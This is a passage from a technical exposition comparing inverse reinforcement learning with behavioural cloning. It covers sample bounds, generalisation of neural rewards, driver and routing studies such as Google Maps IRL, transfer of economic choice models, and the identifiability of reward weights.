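The first step concerns value. Suppose that the machine's feature expectations μ(π) are within a distance ε of the person's, μ_E, and that her weight vector w has length at most 1. Then

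|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The equality holds because the value of a policy is w·μ. The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The length of w must be limited because doubling the weights would double any gap in value.

The bound holds for every weight vector of permitted length. Our driver's weight vector has a length of √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54. If a machine matches her average tolls but takes one minute longer on average, the difference in value is at most 0.54 according to the bound. The actual difference is 0.2. The bound is larger because it must also hold for a driver who has a weight vector of the same length but cares only about minutes.

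The bound applies to value, not to actions. A machine that alternated between free roads of 20 and 40 minutes would match the average totals of someone who drives a free 30-minute road every day, but it would never predict her route correctly.

The second step deals with sampling. Engineers don't know μ_E exactly and have to estimate it by averaging over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that one estimated total is far from the truth. Covering all k features at once multiplies this chance by k, and the combined error can be up to √k times the largest single error. They conclude that it is enough to have

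m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations for the machine's value to be at least the person's minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states does not appear in the formula.

The following figures use δ = 5% and set ε to 10% of the largest possible total reward.

| Features | Number, k | Demonstrations that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and tolls | 2 | about 1,800 |
| One for each region of Abbeel and Ng's grid | 64 | about 100,000 |
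| One for each cell of the grid | 16,384 | about 44 million |

These numbers are far too pessimistic for planning a study. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment with 64 regions, a few demonstrations brought the algorithm close to the expert. How the bound grows is more informative than its size. Dividing each grid cell into four quadruples the number of states. The bound stays the same with one feature per region, but more than quadruples with one feature per cell.

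The formula also contains the square of ε, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a faster rate for linear rewards and noisily rational behaviour, measuring error by the divergence between the actual distribution of trajectories and the one the model predicts. Earlier researchers had proved that this error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it falls in inverse proportion to the number itself, as long as it is measured relative to the best reward the chosen features allow.

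They cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues in which cloning achieves the same rate, by a closely related measure, when the true policy is among those the clone can represent. They remark that one might have expected stronger guarantees for IRL, since it has access to the dynamics and cloning doesn't. So current theory gives IRL no general advantage in how quickly errors shrink in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. In their account, IRL does offer a convenient way to build in structure, such as a reward that is linear in a few features. A designer who can name two features that matter may find it hard to write down directly the set of policies that follow from them.

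### Why the guarantee doesn't cover new roads

The proof compares the feature expectations of two policies under the same dynamics. When the roads change, the person's feature expectations also change, and nobody has observed the new ones. The machine can no longer match them, so it has to derive its behaviour from the weights. The guarantee holds whatever the weights are, which is convenient on the old roads but means that it does not ensure the learned weights are right.

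Abbeel and Ng's projection method, applied earlier to the driver's four roads, shows how badly this can go. By its third round it had come within 0.42 of her feature totals, with weights of +0.26 per minute and −0.33 per dollar. In the new town, these weights give G a reward of 13.0, against 10.1 for E and 6.8 for F. The machine would therefore choose G, a 50-minute drive that the maximum-entropy weights predict she would take on only 6% of trips.

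More demonstrations don't necessarily prevent this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example with two states, two actions and experts in two environments. Actions have no effect on what happens next in one environment and very little in the other. The negative of the true reward therefore explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly, but it leads to poor behaviour in a third environment where actions do matter.

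Guarantees for new environments need further conditions. The usual procedure is to estimate a reward in the old environment and then plan with it in the new one, so any error in the estimate carries over. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves the equations for both environments together. It proves that this removes the leading effect of errors made in the old environment, and it bounds the loss of value in the new one. Experiments with a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the paper's theoretical comparison. Even with this method, the demonstrations must contain the information needed in the new environment.

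### When the reward is a neural network

A designer can avoid choosing features by making the reward a neural network that takes in the raw state, such as a robot's coordinates. The network can represent a very wide range of rewards, so it is closer to having one weight per state than to having two weights on minutes and tolls. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the standard methods for learning such rewards overfit to the demonstrated states.

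In their simplest task, a point starts near one of the four corners of a square and has five steps to reach the centre. The four demonstrations, one from each corner, form an X. Networks trained with maximum-entropy methods learned high rewards along the X and low rewards elsewhere, because these methods raise the reward where the demonstrator went and lower it where the current policy goes instead. With a feature such as distance to the centre, an update on the X would change the reward everywhere. A flexible network has no such constraint, so a point off the X can keep a low reward even if it is close to the goal.

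Szot and colleagues' alternative, BC-IRL, evaluates the reward by the policy it produces. The algorithm improves the policy with a reinforcement-learning step under the current reward, then measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones. It traces this error back through the policy update and adjusts the reward to reduce it. Because the policy explores during training, the reward has to give useful guidance in states the demonstrator never visited. On the point task, BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal.

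To test generalisation, the researchers kept each learned reward fixed and trained new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the original ones. The next table gives the average squared final distance from the goal.

| Method | Original starting positions | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Maximum entropy, computed exactly | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
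| f-IRL | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 | 1.60 |

All the baselines are versions of maximum-entropy IRL. Fu and colleagues had earlier reported that adversarial IRL is robust to changed dynamics.

The pattern supports the researchers' conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Each method had only three runs, and for adversarial IRL and exact maximum entropy the standard errors on the new positions were larger than the averages. Exact maximum entropy also did nearly as badly from the original positions, so most of its error isn't a failure to generalise. When Szot and colleagues trained a policy on the adversarial IRL reward for three times as long, its distance to the goal fell to 0.08. That reward peaked near the goal, but it was so flat away from the X that the learning algorithm took a long time to find the peak, which an exact planner would have found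 more easily.

A harder task used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its tip within 10 centimetres of a target in at most 20 steps. The targets in the 100 demonstrations lay inside a 20-centimetre cube, and the test targets came from larger cubes. Besides behavioural cloning, the comparison included generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't easily tell its behaviour from the expert's.

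| Side of test cube | BC-IRL reward | Adversarial IRL reward | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

Policies trained on the adversarial IRL reward still did far better than cloning at 0.40 metres, but the advantage had disappeared at 0.55 metres. So a flexible reward can generalise over a moderate distance. The comparison also favours the learned rewards, because each was used to train a new policy in a simulator of the test setting, while the cloned and GAIL policies were tested without retraining. Part of the gap therefore comes from the planner relearning how to act.

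Extra demonstrations from the original cube did little for adversarial IRL. In the 0.55-metre test, its success rate was 42% with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100. BC-IRL's success rate rose from 69% to 76%, which is well within the variation between runs. If sampling noise had been the main problem, twenty times as much data should have helped considerably. It seems more likely that even 100 demonstrations contained too little information about distant targets.

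*BC-IRL* compares its learned reward with one hand-chosen feature, in a version of the point task with an obstacle in the way. Szot and colleagues wrote a reward equal to the reduction in distance to the goal at each step, and policies trained on it did better than policies trained on the learned reward. Because the researchers knew where the goal was and set the weight themselves, this didn't test linear IRL. They didn't fit a linear reward on distance features in any of the experiments, so we don't know how it would have compared. It would probably have done well on the task without an obstacle. A reward with squared distance as its only feature is always an upright or inverted bowl, so the four demonstrations would only have had to determine the sign of its weight.

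Two more recent projects make neural rewards generalise better by adding some of the structure that chosen features would have provided. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a robot arm that delivers a mug of coffee near a person, a laptop and a table. The reward network took in 19 numbers, mostly positions and rotations. Each simulated user put a weight of +1, −1 or 0 on each of five features, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. The true reward was therefore linear in those features, but the network wasn't given them.

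The network was trained on demonstrations and written instructions, and it tended to learn accidental patterns in the irrelevant inputs. Hwang and colleagues had a language model read each instruction and list which of the 19 input numbers mattered. During training, they changed the other numbers at random and penalised the network if the reward it computed changed. Without this penalty, the network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable accuracy.

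On a real robot, the penalty reduced the loss from choosing the wrong trajectory by 45%, and by 59% when the researchers supplied the correct list themselves. Using the language model is similar to having a designer choose features, except that the model only selects inputs and the network still has to learn that distances matter. Hwang and colleagues did not test a linear reward on the five true features, which would have been a natural baseline.

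*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains a network to learn two separate summaries of its observations, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. Each summary is trained to stay the same when the other factor changes. The resulting rewards transferred to combinations of dynamics and goals absent from training, and outperformed earlier methods on simulated control and robotics tasks, though the method used limited supervision from the target setting. Together with BC-IRL, these results show that a neural reward can generalise well beyond its demonstrations, but they don't establish whether it can do better than a short list of well-chosen features where such a list exists.

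### How many features to use

Adding features trades one kind of error for another. If the reward has too few features to represent everything the person cares about, the result is an error called *bias*, which no amount of data will fix. Having too many causes *variance*, which means that the fitted weights depend heavily on which trips were in the log and would change with another month of recordings.

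The copying methods in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld show both errors. Memorising an action for each cell gave little bias but high variance. Using one rule per region reduced the variance but introduced a bias that more data couldn't remove. IRL with 64 features, one per region, avoided that bias because the rewards were constant within each region. If the rewards had varied within regions, these features would have biased IRL too.

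The earlier guarantee can be extended to include both errors. Let e be the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and the linear one. Abbeel and Ng point out that performance then degrades gracefully, by an amount proportional to e. The gap can change the value of any policy by at most e/(1 − γ), and the comparison involves two policies, the person's and the machine's. As a share of the largest possible total reward, the machine's shortfall is therefore at most

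2e + √(2k log(2k/δ) / m)

The first term is the bias and the second reflects the variance. Adding features can reduce e but increases k, while adding demonstrations reduces only the second term.

Suppose a designer has 10,000 demonstrations and is considering using 64 features instead of 2. With δ at 5%, the second term rises from 0.04 to 0.32. By this measure, the change is worthwhile only if it reduces e by at least 0.14, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1. With a million demonstrations, a reduction of 0.014 is enough. Since the bound is pessimistic, the real break-even points are probably much lower, but they should also fall as the number of demonstrations grows. The case for using few features therefore weakens as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the new ones come from the kinds of situation in which the designer needs predictions.

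## What do comparisons on simulated and real people show?

Most of the evidence so far has come from grids, robot arms and random test problems. Studies of real or simulated people are more relevant to predicting what a driver will do, but their tests vary in how far they depart from the demonstrations. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review models of how people travel and distinguish what different tests can establish. Held-out trips from the same recordings as the training data show how well a model predicts the same population on the same roads. Tests in a new city, with a new population or under new conditions show whether its predictions generalise. Researchers can check whether a model has recovered what people want only with an actual intervention, such as a new toll, or with simulated people whose true reward they know. A clone with enough data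 can do very well on held-out trips, so the case for learning a reward depends mainly on the other tests.

### A merge that depends on the other driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared IRL with cloning in a simulated encounter between a robot car and a human driver. The robot starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with two trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. The human starts behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot can let the human pass before moving left, and so make less progress, or merge in front of the human and rely on them to slow down. Swamy and colleagues designed the task so that the robot would need to predict how the human reacts to it. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind a human driver to make them move over, and most wrong predictions still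 led to the right plan.

The human driver is a program with a linear reward on five features: how close the other car is, how close the lane edges are, how far the driver has advanced, whether acceleration or steering exceeds set limits, and whether the car is leaving the road. The researchers adjusted the weights until the driving looked natural. At every step, the program finds the best plan for the next five steps and carries out only its first action. It also receives the robot's plan in advance, which avoids an endless regress of each driver predicting the other's predictions.

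The IRL learner has the same five features and the same planner as the simulated human, so it only has to infer the weights. To predict the human's response to a manoeuvre, it runs the planner with those weights. The clones use a neural network with three layers of 128 units to predict the human's actions from the recent movements of both cars, their current states and the robot's plan. Under both approaches, the robot searches for the plan that earns it the most reward given the predicted response. The experiment's score is the reward the robot collects, which depends on how useful the predictions are for planning and only indirectly on their accuracy.

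The clones differed in the interaction data they learned from.

| Learner | Interaction data |
|---|---|
| IRL | The human near a car that drives at constant speed |
| Off-policy clone | The same |
| On-policy clone | The human near the robot, which acts on the clone's latest predictions |
| Clone with idealised exploration | On-policy data, plus the human near a robot that already behaves in the best way for this human |

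IRL and the clones also trained beforehand on recordings of the human driving alone, which covered basics such as staying in lane and getting up to speed. After this training, but before any interaction data, the robot with the reward model planned to merge in front of the human, while the robot with the clone planned to wait and merge behind. The two models made very similar predictions about the human at this stage, but those predictions changed differently when the robot considered a different plan.

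An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that holding speed is worth 10 points of progress to the human, braking is worth 6, and having another car close in front subtracts 7. On an empty road, holding speed scores higher, 10 to 6. If the robot merges in front, holding speed is worth only 3, so the reward model predicts that the human will brake. The clone was trained only on data from a human driving alone, so it could not learn how the human's actions depend on the robot's plan. It therefore predicts that the human will hold their speed whatever the robot does, and a robot that relies on this prediction has good reason to wait.

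The 7 points in this example can't come from recordings of solitary driving, because any cost for closeness fits those recordings equally well. If the cost were 3, holding speed would still score higher, 7 to 6, and the reward model would also predict that the human drives on. Swamy and colleagues report that the preparatory training produced a nonzero weight for closeness to other cars. They acknowledge that with a different starting point, and with interaction data in which the robot did not influence the human, the reward model would have done no better than the off-policy and on-policy clones. The early lead therefore came from a designer's sensible assumption that drivers avoid collisions, not from something the learner discovered in the data.

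The reward model improved further as it received data on the human near a car moving at constant speed. The human reacts only mildly in these encounters, but a linear reward uses the same weight for mild and strong reactions, so the planner can extrapolate from one to the other. The off-policy clone didn't improve with the same data. Its training examples contained nothing like a car cutting in, and the network had no structure that would extend a slight slowdown into hard braking.

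Collecting data with the robot in control did not solve this problem, even though the clone then learns from the situations that its own predictions lead to. The first clone predicted that the human would not make room, so the robot let the human pass. The new data therefore contained no forced merges, and the retrained clone made the same prediction. More rounds of data could not correct this error, because the robot never tried to force a merge.

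Idealised exploration broke the cycle by supplying examples of successful merges. Swamy and colleagues write that this clone matched the reward model's performance with about ten times as much data, but that on average its robot still waited for the human to pass before merging, so it may not have fully caught up. In practice, nobody could collect such data from a robot without already knowing how the human responds. The researchers suggest that recordings of people merging in front of each other could sometimes be used instead. A company with a large fleet of cars may also be able to collect ten times the data, and developers of cloned traffic models rely on logs from such fleets.

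The study also included a robot that learned to drive by trial and error without predicting the human. It needed several orders of magnitude more data and never performed nearly as well as the other methods, partly because it had no model of how the cars move and couldn't plan.

The experiment is limited as a test of learning goals in the same way as Abbeel and Ng's gridworld. The reward model had exactly the right features and the right planner, while the network received only positions, speeds and headings. Swamy and colleagues did not test a clone whose inputs included the five features, such as the closeness that would result from each possible plan. The experiment shows that a correct description of how a driver decides can replace a great deal of data, but not how much of that benefit comes from the list of features and how much from the assumption that the driver plans.

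### Drivers who break the model's assumptions

No real person will match a five-feature model exactly. Swamy and colleagues built eight altered drivers to study *misspecification*, a mismatch between the person and the model's assumptions about features, planning or rationality.

| Altered driver | Difference from the original |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Can't see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of its lane if the robot turns slightly towards it |
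| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Uneven distance | Tolerates cars beside it more than cars in its own lane |
| Bounded controls | Has half the original limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot, which is not one of the model's features |
| Panicking | Has reduced controls and stops at once if a car is less than two car lengths behind |
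| Aggressive | Tries to get in front of the robot |

In one set of tests, the models learned directly from the altered drivers. The clone received idealised data wherever the researchers could generate it. When data were scarce, the reward model still did better with every driver, because its assumptions were close enough to be useful. With enough data, the clone caught up in most cases but never overtook the reward model. This is surprising, because a flexible network should eventually fit a driver whom the five features can't describe.

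Swamy and colleagues traced the result to the robot's planner, which considered only a few steps ahead. They found that the reward model's predictions were also imperfect, but that its errors tended to offset this short horizon. In the clearest example, the model assumed that drivers keep away from other cars, so it predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down more than it did. With an accurate prediction, merging in front would not have been the best choice over those few steps. The wrong prediction made merging look worthwhile, and the merge earned the robot more reward over the whole run than waiting.

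If the goal is to predict where the human will be in two seconds, this result counts against the reward model, even though the robot using it scored higher. Swamy and colleagues say that in other settings the model's errors could hurt a short-sighted planner instead of helping it. They expect clones with enough data from the right situations to outperform misspecified reward models on average. There is also no general theoretical reason to expect errors of this kind to be harmless.

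The other set of tests bears more directly on new settings. The researchers trained both models on the original driver, then tested them on the altered drivers without retraining. Both models did better when the alteration was small, and they kept their earlier performance on the blind-spot-protective and lane-prediction drivers, which behaved much like the original. The reward model did better than the clone on the aggressive and obstructed-view drivers. It also did better on the myopic, bounded-controls and panicking drivers, where unfamiliar inputs led the clone to predict poorly.

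Those last three drivers are slower than the original, so they are easier to merge in front of. A robot that always merged, without predicting anything, would probably have done well against them too. So the transfer tests favour the reward model, but they are weaker evidence of good prediction than the number of successes suggests. They do meet one of the stricter standards for a test, since the behaviour was new and the researchers knew each driver's true reward. But the same researchers chose both the alterations and the original features, and they caution that real people may differ from the model in other ways.

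### Real drivers on familiar roads

With real drivers, nobody knows the true reward or the complete list of features, so researchers usually measure how well a model predicts recorded routes. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their maximum-entropy model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The features described each stretch of road by properties such as its type and number of lanes, so the model learned drivers' preferences for kinds of road rather than for individual streets. On full routes, the model's predicted route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with about 72% for a planner that minimised travel time. Other IRL methods came within a few percentage points of the maximum-entropy model.

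One of these competitors was maximum margin planning, which looks for weights that make the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a clear margin. This doesn't fit drivers who take different routes on different days. Ziebart and colleagues argue that the method has trouble when no single policy is much better than the rest, which noise in the data often causes. Noisy rationality avoids this problem because it allows for several reasonable routes.

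All of these methods planned routes on the same map of Pittsburgh, so the comparison shows that weights on several road features predict routes better than travel time alone, and that the choice of IRL method makes a smaller difference. It does not measure the advantage of IRL over a behavioural clone. The test trips were held out from training, but the drivers, the city and the general traffic conditions stayed the same. Some of these trips may have linked places that no training trip had linked, which is a modest form of generalisation, but they did not show how the drivers would respond to a closed bridge or a new toll.

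*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) used the same kind of model, with data from over 25 taxi drivers, to predict a driver's next turn, predict the route to a known destination, and infer an unknown destination. The last task shows a practical benefit of combining a reward with a planner. Suppose a driver goes to the office and the airport equally often, and turns left at the first junction on 80% of office trips and 20% of airport trips. If she turns left, the probability that she is going to the office is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. The planner can use the same set of weights to calculate the probability of a left turn for any destination on the map. A clone needs the destination as an input and enough examples to learn how it affects each turn.

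*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which describes the 360-million-parameter model mentioned earlier, comes closest to showing how well a few features can work on real roads. The researchers used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for evaluation, from different dates within the same two weeks. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. The app was navigating during these trips, so some of the recorded routes probably reflect its advice as well as people's own preferences.

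The features included predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. Because training on the whole world required a lot of computation, the researchers compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, from Syracuse to Kolkata. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the entire recorded route exactly. The results below are for their own IRL method with each type of reward, and for two baselines that did not learn from trips.

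| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear in the features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One weight per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus segment weights | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

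For cars, the linear reward gained 2.8 percentage points over the hand-tuned baseline, a little over a third of the best reward's 7.6-point gain. The linear reward had thousands of parameters because the researchers fitted separate weights for each region of the world. That is more than a model with one weight for minutes and one for tolls, but far fewer than the best model had. A neural network on the same kind of information added less than one point. Most of the remaining gain came from giving each road segment its own weight.

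Segment weights apply to indicator features for individual road segments, so they don't help on a new road. They did well here because the test trips used the same roads as a huge number of training trips, which provided enough data to estimate the weights on busy roads.

Segment weights also don't always describe what people want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Hand-tuned penalties sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned model gave the gated segment a large positive adjustment, which made the predicted route match real trips. This adjustment corrected an error in the map and didn't reflect a preference among drivers. Tran and colleagues warn more generally that a flexible reward can absorb measurement errors, unavailable roads and congestion, and then look like a preference.

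The ranking of the rewards also depends on what the predictions are for. A navigation app needs one good route, which exact matches measure reasonably well. Planning around other drivers also requires estimates of how likely their other options are. The researchers measured this with the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded route, where lower is better. For cars, the linear reward scored 3.9 and the segment weights alone scored 26.7, which suggests that the segment model sometimes put almost all its probability on a route the driver didn't take. Combining segment weights with a neural network lowered the score to 2.9.

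The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less than the choice of reward, as long as the algorithm allowed for noisy behaviour. With linear rewards, three such algorithms matched between 45.2% and 45.5% of car routes. Maximum margin planning matched 42.4%, slightly below the hand-tuned baseline. With the best type of reward, the new algorithm beat its closest IRL competitor by only 0.2 percentage points. The new algorithm treats a traveller as choosing noisily among all routes for a set number of steps, then following the best route to the destination. Ten steps gave the best accuracy, and the researchers suggest that people may consider many options nearby and simplify the rest of the journey.

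In the worldwide test, the full model raised exact matches for cars from 42.8% to 49.6%, a reported relative increase of 15.9% over the hand-tuned baseline. For two-wheelers in the nine test areas, the relative increase was 24.1%. These gains are large for such a mature product, but they do not show how IRL compares with cloning, because the baseline was a hand-written reward.

The researchers argue against learning a policy because it would need separate entries for every destination and would have to run again at each step of every requested route. They also point out that route prediction is equivalent to supervised classification in which every possible route is a class. The driver's choice between two roads was a small case of this. An ordinary classifier can't list infinitely many routes, so IRL uses the structure of the road network to do the calculation.

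In the study's one test away from the training roads, the researchers applied the weights learned in each region to other regions, and accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to local preferences, though differences in maps, traffic and road rules could also explain it. The drop limits how far we can trust a reward learned in one city to describe people in another, even when both cities have the same features. The study didn't test a behavioural clone, so it doesn't show whether a clone's accuracy would have fallen more.

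### Options that nobody had chosen before

Forecasting demand for a new transport service is a harder test, because nobody has been able to choose the service yet. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Daniel McFadden, who predicted demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's then-new rapid transit system. McFadden used the conditional logit, the economists' version of noisy rationality for a single choice. He estimated the weights from commuters' choices among the existing ways to travel, and treated the railway as another option with its own travel times and fares. The same calculation predicted the driver's choices among roads E, F and G in her new town.

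The model's forecast is usually quoted as 6.3% of commuting trips and the outcome as 6.2%, while the official forecast was about 15%. The intervention was real, and the model's prediction was made before the result was known.

One close match is still little evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are. In a survey of 1,000 commuters, the standard error of a 6% share is about 0.8 percentage points, so even a perfect model would usually miss by more than 0.1 points. The total can also be correct because errors cancel out, such as too many predicted riders from one suburb and too few from another. Nor is the success separate evidence that commuters pursue a goal, since a clone that scored each option by its time and cost would have made the same forecast.

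Forecasts of this kind are still uncommon in research on learned rewards. Tran and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 15 August 2026, find the strongest transport evidence in planning on large networks, learning context-dependent rewards, inference from incomplete trips, and generating daily schedules. They judge the evidence on actual interventions and on transfer between networks as limited. Even recent work therefore leaves the comparison between IRL and cloning largely unsettled for travellers who face a new road or toll.

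Tran and colleagues also explain why the effects of an intervention are hard to predict from preferences alone. If the driver's town opens a fast free road, her weights may correctly predict that she will switch to it. But if thousands of other people switch too, the road fills up and its travel time rises. A forecast for the whole town therefore needs a model of how everyone's choices affect congestion, as well as a reward that fits each driver. An error in the congestion model can make the forecast wrong even when the weights are right.

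Andrews and colleagues tested transfer more systematically, although with gambles instead of journeys. They gathered data on 44 groups of people from 14 experimental papers. Participants had stated the certain amount of money they would find as attractive as a lottery with two possible prizes. The average group gave about 2,750 such answers.

The researchers compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods. Their version of expected utility theory describes a person's attitude to risk with one parameter. Cumulative prospect theory uses four, which also account for people treating gains and losses differently and giving too much or too little weight to some probabilities. The flexible methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on examples similar to the new one. The inputs to all four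 were the two prizes and the probability of the larger one.

When training and test answers came from the same group, the flexible methods predicted more accurately in 38 of the 44 groups. Their advantage was small. Prospect theory's average error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. Someone who looked only at these held-out results would choose a flexible method.

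Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the lowest error any of their methods could achieve when fitted directly to the test group, so a score of 1 means the method matched that lowest error. The table gives the range of the middle 90% of scores.

| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
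| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The economic model and the random forest both sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest's worst failures were much larger. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap, which suggests that more varied data can partly replace the structure of an economic model. The economic model kept its advantage in the worst cases when the researchers relaxed the assumption that the groups were a random sample from one larger population.

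The flexible methods had failed mainly when the lotteries were new, and new people had not been a particular problem. To test whether the methods had learned peculiarities of one group of people that didn't apply to the next, Andrews and colleagues transferred the methods between samples from a study covering 30 countries. Twenty-nine of the samples had considered the same 27 lotteries, and the remaining sample had considered 23 of them. The ranges of transfer error were almost identical.

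In a simple example from the paper, the training data contain only a coin toss for $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. Expected utility theory explains this value as a dislike of risk, while a decision tree just predicts $3. If another group values the same coin toss at $4, both methods are wrong by a dollar. But if people are offered a new lottery that pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and they value it at $11, the fitted utility model predicts that value to within about 20 cents. The tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

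Neither economic model is a linear reward, and valuing a lottery takes no planning over several steps, so the numbers don't apply directly to drivers. But the pattern matches the driver's move to a new town, where the driver stayed the same and the clone without shared features failed because the roads were new.

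## Which demonstrations fix the weights well enough for a new setting?

Expected utility theory had only one parameter to learn, so people's answers about one coin toss were enough to value a new lottery. A driver's reward has at least two weights, and a log of her trips may not determine them, however many trips it contains. A weight, or a combination of weights, is *identifiable* if the demonstrations would determine it given enough data.

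### What one kind of trip leaves open

Suppose the log contains only choice 1, where the driver pays $2 to save 10 minutes on 73.1% of trips. If she gives weight a to each minute saved and weight b to each dollar spent, these trips give only one equation, 10a − 2b = 1. Every pair of weights that satisfies it fits the log exactly. Here are three such pairs, with their predictions for choice 2, where she can pay $4 to save 5 minutes.

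| Weight per minute | Weight per dollar | Choice 1, trips on toll road B | Choice 2, trips on toll road D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 73% | 62% |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| −0.3 | −1.0 | 73% | 8% |

A driver with the weights in the top row doesn't care about money, while one with the weights in the bottom row would rather drive for three more minutes than pay a dollar. Another year of data on choice 1 would not help tell them apart, because moving down a row adds 1 to both the value of the 10 saved minutes and the penalty for the $2 toll, and the two changes cancel.

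The fitting method described earlier still returns a single answer. If it starts with both weights at zero and follows the gradient in small steps, it stops at about −0.096 per minute and +0.019 per dollar. These weights fit the log perfectly, but they imply that the driver slightly enjoys paying tolls, and they predict road D on 64% of trips. The toll weight depends on where the algorithm started, which can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

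Varied conditions can solve the problem without any trips on C or D. Suppose roadworks sometimes lengthen B from 10 minutes to 15, and she takes B on half her trips on those days. Even odds have a logarithm of 0, so 5a − 2b = 0. Together with the original equation, this gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.5.

The size of the variation matters too. If the roadworks add only one minute, her share of trips on B falls to 69%, and the second equation is 9a − 2b = 0.8. The solution is the same, but the two equations are so similar that small sampling errors change the estimated weights a lot. With 1,000 trips under each condition, the standard error of a is about 0.10, half the size of the weight. With a five-minute delay, it is about 0.02.

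*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes the general problem. Choices give no information about a change in the weights that adds the same amount to the reward of every available option. This happens when a feature never varies between options, or when two features always vary together, as they would if every toll road charged $1 for each five minutes saved. For a fixed environment, Amin and colleagues prove an error bound inversely proportional to how much the options vary in the direction where they vary least.

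### Different rewards, same behaviour

Behaviour over many steps creates further ambiguities. Ng and Russell called the general problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. A rule like this selects one of the many rewards that fit, but adds no evidence about which is correct.

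Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state doesn't change which policies are best, provided that every policy collects the constant equally often. Amin and colleagues prove that, for rewards on states, this is the only change that leaves the best policies the same in every possible task. Policies may not collect the constant equally often when journeys differ in length. For example, a bonus of 1 for each road used would favour routes made up of many short roads.

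Noisy rationality removes two other ambiguities. If people always choose a best action, a reward of zero fits any behaviour, and doubling all the weights doesn't change the predicted choices. Under noisy rationality, setting the weights to zero or doubling them does change the predictions, so the modeller can infer the scale of the weights from the log if the assumed amount of noise is right.

*Potential shaping* causes more trouble. It adds a bonus or penalty for arriving somewhere and cancels it when the person leaves. At the driver's fork in the new town, the left road led to a river with a toll bridge and a free detour. A learned reward might include a penalty of 3 for taking the left road and a bonus of 3 for leaving the river by either route.

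| Road | True reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left road | −1 | −4 |
| Bridge | −5 | −2 |
| Detour | −8 | −5 |
| Right road | −3 | −3 |
| Free road after the right road | −2 | −2 |

Every complete route has the same total under both rewards, so both predict that she turns right on 72% of trips. Suppose the council diverts the left road so that it joins the free road on the other side. The true reward gives the left route −3 and the right route −5, so she turns left on 88% of trips. The reshaped reward gives the left route −6, because she incurs the penalty but no longer reaches the river, where it was cancelled, so it predicts that she turns left on only 27% of trips.

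Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how large this ambiguity is for noisily rational behaviour. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and makes those numbers the values of the states:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

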